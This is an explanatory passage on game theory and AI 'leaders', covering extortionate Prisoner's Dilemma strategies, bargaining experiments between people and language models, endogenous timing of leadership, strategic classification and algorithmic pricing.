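The leaders in these experiments moved only once, but a leader in a repeated game can commit to a rule for reacting to the other player's earlier moves. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a very effective rule of this kind. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, is about a game that two players repeat many times. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

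An extortionate strategy makes the leader's average payoff exceed 1 by a fixed multiple of the amount by which the partner's exceeds 1. With a multiple, or extortion factor, of 3, the leader can follow this rule:

| What happened last round | Leader's payoff | Partner's payoff | Leader's chance of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the leader cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
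| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers look arbitrary, but there is a simple reason why they work.

1. Count the leader's choice last round as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Subtract this from its chance of cooperating now. After mutual cooperation, for example, the change is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26.
2. In every row, this change equals 1/26 of the leader's payoff above 1, minus three times the partner's payoff above 1. After mutual cooperation that is (2 − 3 × 2)/26, which is again −4/26.
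3. Over a long game, the changes average out to zero, because the leader's overall rate of cooperation is the same whether we start counting from the first round or the second.
4. So the leader's average payoff above 1 must equal three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

The partner can't alter this ratio, so she does best by always cooperating, which makes both payoffs as large as possible. The leader then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the leader averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 10/11 and 30/11, so the leader gets 75% of the total gain. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 3.

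A higher factor gives the leader more. With a factor of 10, a partner who always cooperates averages 1.31 and the leader about 4.13. As the factor grows, the partner's payoff approaches 1 and the leader's approaches 4.33, so the leader can take nearly the whole gain as long as the partner keeps choosing her best reply for a reward that shrinks toward zero. If she holds back instead, the same ratio works in her favour, because for every unit she gives up, the leader loses three units with a factor of 3 and ten with a factor of 10.

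In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play 60 rounds of the game for money against a computer program, without telling them it was one. Some programs were extortionate. Others were generous, meaning that whenever the two players earned less than they would have under full cooperation, the program bore the larger part of the shortfall.

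The extortionate programs earned more than each of the people they played against, which is mathematically guaranteed. But they earned less than the generous programs, because people facing them refused to cooperate fully. By refusing, these people gave up some of their own earnings but made the programs lose more.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), by Zhijian Wang and colleagues, reports the opposite result. Their participants played 500 rounds and knew that the opponent was a computer. Once they had learned how the game worked, people cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

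The two experiments differ in both length and disclosure, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each mattered. Both could plausibly have an effect. In a longer game, people have more time to discover that cooperating earns them more even against an extortioner, and they lose more by resisting if it never works. People who know the opponent is a program also have two fewer reasons to resist, since they can't hurt its feelings or, if its rule is fixed, change its behaviour.

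Wang's version is more worrying for an AI leader, because a deployed system often has long relationships with its users, and they usually know what they are dealing with. But these extortioners followed fixed rules and did not converse with people, who may respond differently to a system that can discuss the terms.

### People bargaining with a language model

Studies of people and machines long predate language models, and most found people less cooperative with machines than with other people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2022 review of 138 papers that reported weaker emotional responses to machines and lower cooperation with them. It also cites a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues, in which giving a program scripted messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation and raised it to the level seen between people. Newer experiments use models that can converse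 or bargain without a script.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on dividing a gain. In each of ten rounds, 78 students in Osaka bargained over how to divide 100 points. They earned 40 yen per point from one round chosen at random. A third of the students bargained with each other, and the rest knowingly bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

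One side opened with an offer. If the other refused, she made a counteroffer, and if the opener refused that, he made a final offer. Waiting was expensive. For each stage of delay, the opener's points kept 60% of their value and the other player's kept 40%. Working backwards gives the theoretical offer:

- In the final stage, the opener could offer almost nothing and keep 100 points, worth 36 after two delays.
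- In the middle stage, the other player would therefore have to offer him 60 points, which are also worth 36. She would keep 40, worth 16 to her.
- An opening offer of 16 is therefore enough.

Almost nobody offered so little, including the model.

| Who makes the opening offer to whom | Average offer | Acceptance of offers below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 16 | always, if at least 16 |
| Person to person | 41.7 | 85% |
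| Person to AI | 38.2 | 83% |
| AI to person | 40.0 | 86% |
| AI to person, with its earnings sometimes paid to another participant | 40.7 | 98% |

People accepted unequal offers from the AI about as often as from each other. Those who refused the AI always ended up worse off. The most a person could get by refusing was 100 points, worth 40 after discounting, so refusing an offer of 40 could never leave them better off. This is a poor test of the fifth premise, because GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 128 of 130 openings. The 86% acceptance rate therefore almost entirely reflects responses to one fairly generous offer, and the results don't show how many people would have accepted 16.

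In other respects, the students were tougher on the AI, offering it less than they offered each other. People in the leader's role, who made the opening offer, averaged 56.3 points after discounting against the AI and 51.4 against other people. They did better against the AI because it was a soft opponent. It sometimes refused offers that would have earned it more points than refusing did, and when it rejected an opening offer, its counteroffer usually gave the person more than half.

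In the last row of the table, the AI's points could become another participant's pay, and people accepted almost every offer. This may not carry over to companies that use an AI to bargain on their behalf, because the beneficiary was a fellow participant who had no part in setting the offer. Customers may be less considerate towards a company that designed the system to take as much from them as possible.

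People's acceptance of the AI's unequal offers also rose over the ten rounds and stayed close to 100% near the end. In the last five rounds, people were more willing to accept such offers from the AI than from a person. Those who had faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment afterwards. Fu and colleagues suggest that people may see an unfair offer from an AI as less intentional and so less blameworthy.

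Results from other bargaining experiments are mixed. Borthakur and colleagues found that people in a repeated ultimatum game refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. Erlei and colleagues found that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money. This suggests that an AI leader could lose some followers before it makes an offer, if they can deal with someone else.

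### When the partner can talk

Anwar and Georgalos studied 234 people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them playing against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player got 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player got nothing.

Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. This difference was marginally significant and faded in the last games.

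The AI opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, rarely defected first and usually copied its partner's previous move. It made little attempt to take more than an equal share. People trusted it in return. When players could chat every round, 40% of people who faced the AI were best described as unconditional cooperators, compared with 15% of those who faced a person. People who faced a person were more likely to reciprocate, cooperating only as long as the other player did.

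An extortioner benefits from people who cooperate unconditionally. But Anwar and Georgalos warn that cooperation was so common that they rarely saw how people reacted to defection, so those who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to stop. The threats people made are a little more informative. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

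People also expect different things from language models than from other people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studies a game in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. The equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. Playing for money, people chose lower numbers against language models than against people, and chose zero more often. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. People who expect an AI leader to cooperate may not check whether its offer is good.

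Without conversation, knowing that an AI is involved tends to reduce trust. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues with over 3,000 online participants and five games, including the ultimatum game. Fu and colleagues cite the same team for the finding that proposers offer less when a language model decides for the responder. Because the AI is the follower in that case, the finding doesn't show how people treat an AI leader.

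### How much the model asks for

We can't observe whether people would let a leader take the whole gain unless the leader tries to, and current models often don't. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie*, had language models play both roles in the ultimatum game and varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. As proposers, the models gave up a large share of the money, and more when the responder was human. Some models kept nearly the maximum, others made offers like those of people, and others gave away more than half.

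BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), a research brief on Araujo and Uhlig's study, suggests that models may imitate human fairness because human text dominates their training data. Imitating fairness is different from placing a stable weight on the other player's payoff. Araujo and Uhlig found that they could predict a model's behaviour only after accounting for the stakes and the type of opponent, so an equal split of a few dollars is weak evidence of how a model would negotiate a salary.

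An AI negotiator's instructions also affect how people respond to it. *Brave new procurement deals* reports three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, in which participants played suppliers negotiating with a ChatGPT-based buyer. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when instructed to be competitive rather than collaborative. But suppliers trusted the competitive chatbot less, were less satisfied with the outcome, and were less keen to deal with it again. Those later losses don't appear in the price, so an AI leader that maximised its profit over a single deal would ignore them.

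Some conditions favour the AI even without such instructions. In a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang, which Fu and colleagues describe, people acting as retailers bargained with language models acting as suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. In most conditions, the results were similar to those of bargaining between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

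None of these models could bind itself as the seller in the quality game does. GPT-5.4 moved first in the Osaka experiment, but after a refusal it had to consider the counteroffer. In theory, if it could have committed to refusing every counteroffer and to offering nothing at the end, it could have opened with an offer of almost nothing instead of 16. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the AI could state a rule in conversation and usually followed it, but nothing forced it to. Some other studies compare people and AI without having them interact. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips in groups of three, and language models then played the same games separately.

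An AI seller choosing between promises of 51% and 87.5% would need to know whether more than about 18% of its customers would refuse the lower one. In Osaka, 14% of people refused an AI's offer below half, nearly always 40 points out of 100, and a lower offer would presumably have met more refusals. But acceptance there rose with practice, and Wang's participants learned to cooperate with programs that took most of the gain. The share who refuse may therefore be above 18% at first and below it after a few hundred purchases.

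## Who ends up leading

The last premise in the argument about AI leaders is that the AI leads. Every example so far has assigned the leader's role to one player. In practice, both sides may be able to move first, or both may prefer to wait.

### Choosing when to move

In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (working paper 1988, journal article 1990), Hamilton and Slutsky let the players choose when to move. In one version of their two-period model, each player announces whether she will move early or late, and the players then act in that order. If both announce the same period, they act simultaneously.

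The table gives a firm's own profit under this rule in the earlier output and price games.

| | Output game, rival early | Output game, rival late | Price game, rival early | Price game, rival late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm moves early | 16 | 18 | 32 | 32.14 |
| Firm moves late | 9 | 16 | 33.15 | 32 |

In the output game, moving early is better whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore move early and earn 16 each, and neither leads. In the price game, each firm does best by moving in a different period from its rival. One firm therefore leads and the other follows, but the model doesn't determine which.

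A player who moves early either leads or chooses at the same time as the other player. If the simultaneous game has one equilibrium and she can commit to any mix of her actions, she gets at least her Nash payoff in either case. So the followers in earlier examples were worse off under leadership only because they couldn't move early. The customer who pays the levy gets 0.5 if she lets the seller lead and 1 if she moves early, so she would never let it lead. In the original quality game she gets 1 either way because the seller takes the whole gain from leading. She therefore has no reason to wait, even though the gain depends on her waiting.

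Most customers of a large company can't choose to move early. A customer would have to commit to a decision before reading the seller's promise, and the seller would have to know that she had committed.

### The risk of committing at the same time

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other version, a player can move early only by committing to a specific choice, without knowing whether the other player is doing the same. A player who waits sees any commitment the other has made. Leading is therefore risky, because if both firms in the output game commit to the leader's output of 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Schelling had already noticed that a player might hold back for fear of such a clash.

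Two plausible equilibria remain, each with one firm leading and the other waiting. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) choose between them using John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion of risk dominance. Under this criterion, players who are unsure which of two equilibria to expect settle on the less risky one.

Suppose firm A has no costs and firm B pays 2 for each unit it makes. A would produce 7 units if it led, and B would produce 4 if it led. If each firm can only commit to its leader output or wait, their profits are as follows, with A's on the left.

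| | B commits to 4 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 7 | 7, −4 | 24.5, 2.25 |
| A waits | 16, 8 | 21.78, 7.11 |

A should commit if it thinks there is at least a 77% chance that B will wait. B needs to be 88% sure that A will wait, because it gains less from leading and loses money if both commit. To find the risk-dominant equilibrium in a small game like this, we take each equilibrium and multiply the amounts that the two firms would lose by abandoning it. The product is 2.72 × 6.25 = 17 when A leads and 0.89 × 9 = 8 when B leads, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which A leads.

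This shortcut can mislead because firms can commit to any output. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore solve the full game, tracing how each firm's beliefs adjust from initial uncertainty towards an equilibrium. The low-cost firm still leads. Buyers pay a lower price and the firms earn a higher total profit than if the high-cost firm led.

Their result depends on the number of periods. If there are three periods instead of two, the low-cost firm waits in the first because it expects to lead later if nobody has committed yet. The high-cost firm can then safely commit in the first period and lead. A fourth period reverses the result again. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that a model with a few separate periods is a poor way to represent commitment.

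### Leading reluctantly

In price competition, each firm would usually rather follow, because the follower can undercut the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens still find that the low-cost firm leads here too.

Suppose that in the earlier price game A has no costs and B pays 1 per unit. A earns 0.90 more by following than by leading, and B earns 0.94 more. Both firms wait at first. As each becomes more convinced that the other will keep waiting, leading becomes more attractive, because both firms earn more when one of them leads than when they choose at the same time. A has less to gain from waiting, so it gives in first and earns 34.32, compared with 35.22 as the follower.

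If each firm can only commit to its leader price or wait, the high-cost firm leads, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer in this case. In the full game, a cautious firm can commit to a safer price between its leader and follower prices. The low-cost firm is the first to find this worthwhile, so it leads. Whatever the number of periods, both firms wait until just before the market opens, and the low-cost firm then moves slightly before the high-cost firm.

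So a seller whose AI gives it lower costs than its rivals may well become the price leader, but it would earn more by following. Consumer surplus is also lower than if the high-cost firm had led.

### Timing in the laboratory

People don't choose their timing as reliably as the theory predicts. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, had 70 participants play the output game in which firms first announce when they will move. Moving early was always the better choice. Participants who changed partners every round chose to move early 57% of the time in the first ten rounds and 72% in the last ten. Those who kept the same partner did so about half the time throughout.

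In the groups with changing partners, followers produced more than their best reply, and both leaders and followers earned less than players who chose at the same time. Fonseca, Müller and Normann suggest that some people like to put off decisions, even when waiting puts them at a disadvantage.

*Playing Cournot although they shouldn't* (Fonseca, Huck and Normann, 2005) tested the prediction that the low-cost firm leads when firms choose output, and found that simultaneous play was the most common result. The theory predicted behaviour better when firms set prices. In that game, Fonseca (2019) found that low-cost firms moved first more often than high-cost firms, and that 40% to 57% of observations fitted the equilibrium, depending on the treatment. Fonseca reports that the figure was only about 5% in an earlier test of Hamilton and Slutsky's output model. Leadership in the price game benefits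 both firms and narrows the gap between their profits, which may be why people accept it more readily.

### The slower side leads

Many AI systems and their users adapt to each other repeatedly, so neither side makes a single first move. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play then depends on how often each side updates. They study strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, as loan applicants might by opening extra credit cards to raise their credit scores.

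If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the emails that get past it, so the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best by choosing the emails that will get the most favourable response from the retrained filter. In general, the faster side has time to reach its best reply between the slower side's moves, so the slower side should choose with that reply in mind.

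Zrnic and colleagues cite a case that Möhlmann and Zalmanson observed among Uber drivers. Groups of drivers sometimes logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would register a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. Because the algorithm reacted quickly, the drivers had the first move.

#### A lender and its applicants

Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides can be better off when users lead. They use linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of measured features. A version with one feature shows how the result works.

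A lender uses one feature of each applicant to predict how well they will repay. The feature's original value has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true outcome equals that value plus random noise. The lender's prediction is *k* times the feature it observes. Applicants want a high prediction, and each can freely add up to *B* to the feature without changing the true outcome. Everyone adds the same amount *s*.

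The applicants' payoff is the amount they add to the average prediction, *ks*. The lender's excess loss is half its average squared error, leaving out the part due to noise:

½[(1 − *k*)² + *k*²*s*²].

For a given *s*, this is smallest when *k* = 1/(1 + *s*²). The more applicants inflate the feature, the less weight the lender gives it. Let *B* = 2.

- If the lender leads, applicants respond to any positive *k* by adding the full 2. The lender expects this and sets *k* = 1/5.
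- If the applicants lead, they expect the lender to reply with 1/(1 + *s*²), so their payoff is *s*/(1 + *s*²). This is highest at *s* = 1, and the lender replies with *k* = 1/2.

| | Amount added | Lender's weight | Applicants' payoff | Lender's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The same figures hold with several features if the features are uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance, and *B* limits the total distance that applicants can move. The applicants' payoff is then measured in units of the length (norm) of the vector of true coefficients, and the lender's loss in units of that length squared.

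If *B* is 1 or less, the order of play makes no difference. Applicants who lead want to add 1, or as much of it as they can, so they use their whole budget in both cases.

If both sides chose at once, the applicants would add 2 and the lender would set *k* to 0.2, as when the lender leads, so the lender gains nothing from leading. If the applicants lead, they gain 0.1 and the lender's loss falls by 0.15. These figures are in different units, so the leader's share has no meaning here.

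The applicants gain by committing to restraint, which they can do only if they act as one player, as the Uber drivers did when they coordinated. Suppose everyone else adds 1 and the lender's weight is 0.5. An applicant who adds 2 gets 1 instead of 0.5, and she is too small a part of the data to change the weight. If all applicants reason this way, they all add 2, the lender sets its weight at 0.2, and both sides return to the outcome in the first row of the table.

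The result also depends on the lender's prediction having no constant term, although most regressions include one. With a constant, the lender could subtract the average amount that applicants added and set *k* to 1. Its excess loss would then be zero and the applicants would gain nothing, whoever led.

Zrnic and colleagues also study a classifier that sorts people into two groups, where only people in the less favourable group change their features. Both sides do at least as well when users lead as when they follow. In simulations with *B* = 2, both did better with users leading when 10% or 50% of people belonged to the favourable group, and the order made no difference when 90% did.

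Leading doesn't always benefit users. Suppose the seller in the quality game adjusts its service after every change in its customers' behaviour. The customers then lead, and the seller can no longer commit to good service. Bad service is its best reply to anything they do, so they never buy and each side gets 1.

Zrnic and colleagues assume users have a fixed speed and only the company can choose its own. If both sides could choose and both preferred to lead, each might keep slowing down, and they might never interact.

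### Pricing algorithms of unequal speed

Slowness can also act as a commitment between two companies. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes a study by Brown and MacKay of hourly prices for allergy drugs at five US online retailers in 2018 and 2019. Each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, some much more often than others. The faster retailers reacted quickly to the slower ones and consistently charged less.

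We would expect this pattern if the slower retailers were price leaders. In the earlier price example, the leader charges more and earns less than the follower, but it would earn even less if it sped up and both firms set prices at the same time. A firm may also want to stay slow in Brown and MacKay's model.

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) finds that firms may choose slow algorithms to prolong a period of high prices. A regulator who looked only at long-run prices would miss the harm to buyers.

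*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that when one seller's algorithm follows a no-regret rule, another seller can bring prices close to the monopoly level without reacting to what the algorithm does.

Pricing algorithms in the same market usually run on different schedules, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), because firms differ in computing resources and information, and because events such as inventory changes can trigger an update. Governments can impose a common schedule, as Western Australia has done since 2001 by requiring petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, to make the market more transparent to consumers. Under such a rule, neither firm in the price example could lead that day, and both would charge 4.

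But a fast algorithm can also lead. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models an algorithm as a rule that turns the rival's current price into the seller's next price. Prices can change at every moment, but sellers revise the rules only from time to time, so the rule is a commitment. Suppose a fast seller in the price example always matches its rival's price, and the rival knows this. A rival that charges *p* sells 12 − *p* units, so it does best to charge 6, and both firms earn 36. The fast seller moves second but earns more than the 33.15 it would get if the rival expected it always to choose its best reply. Buyers pay the same price that a cartel would charge.

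### Sending an agent

A follower can also commit by letting someone else choose for her. In *Reversing Roles*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Ludwick (1994) studies two firms whose owners hire managers to choose output. Before the managers choose, each owner offers a contract that rewards a combination of profit and sales. A manager whose pay depends partly on sales behaves as though each unit cost less to make than it does.

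The table applies Ludwick's formulas to a version of the output game in which both firms have the same positive unit cost and the price starts 12 above that cost. The rows without sales incentives match the earlier figures.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once, no sales incentives | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Leader commits, no sales incentives | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
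| Both choose at once, owners set incentives | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Leader commits, owners set incentives | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

In the last row, the follower's owner makes its manager act as though each unit cost 4 less. The leader's manager knows that this rival will produce a lot whatever happens, so he cuts his output from 6 to 4. In effect, the follower's owner has moved before the leader. The leader's owner would gain nothing from offering a sales incentive too, because a manager who moves first already takes the follower's reply into account.

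Delegation raises the follower's profit from 9 to 12 and lowers the leader's from 18 to 8. The follower still earns less than the 16 it would earn if both firms chose at once without managerial incentives. The leader's owner would prefer its manager to wait and choose at the same time as his rival, but Ludwick proves that no contract of this type would persuade him to.

The leader's manager must know the follower's contract and believe it. Otherwise he will assume the follower's manager maximises profit and will produce 6.

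A customer in the quality game could use an AI assistant in the same way. Suppose she instructs it to buy only if good service is certain, and the seller sees the instruction before making its promise. The seller then does best to promise good service every time, and each side gets 2. Unlike the customer who pretended to have a better alternative, she doesn't need to deceive anyone.

A customer's instruction gains her nothing if the seller has already promised everyone good service half the time, or if the seller never sees it. A large seller has little reason to study one customer's instructions, but more reason to study the default settings of a popular assistant. By the earlier calculation, the seller would raise its promise to everyone if a fifth of customers used an assistant that refused any promise giving them less than 40% of the joint gain. But if the seller could tell which customers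 used that assistant, it would make the better promise only to them.

Handing the decision to a machine may not help by itself. Dvorak and colleagues saw lower offers when a language model decided for the responder. For delegation to help, the other side has to know that the agent will refuse a poor offer.

### When a deployed system leads

A chatbot with frozen weights replies to what the user writes, so the user moves first within a conversation. But the company set how the chatbot would reply before the conversation began, much as the price-matching seller set its rule. The chatbot is therefore a leader if users can learn how it behaves and the company doesn't change it faster than they can adjust.

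A recommendation system that retrains daily on what people click is closer to a follower. Whether its users can lead depends on how it learns. If it learns one policy from everyone's data, users need to coordinate to lead, as the Uber drivers did. If they adapt separately, each responds to the current version, and the result is much the same as if neither side led. If the system learns about each person separately, a single user can lead it, as the customer did when she refused offers so that she would get better ones later.

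A company that retrains quickly can still take back the lead by fixing the retraining rule in advance. Suppose the lender announces that it will give the feature full weight if applicants add no more than 0.1 on average, and ignore it otherwise. Applicants who act together will add 0.1, which lowers their payoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the lender's excess loss from 0.25 to 0.005. If they act separately, each will add 2 whatever the rule, because nobody can change the average alone. The lender must then ignore the feature, so the applicants get nothing and the lender's excess loss is 0.5, worse than the 0.4 it would have had by committing to a weight of 0.2.
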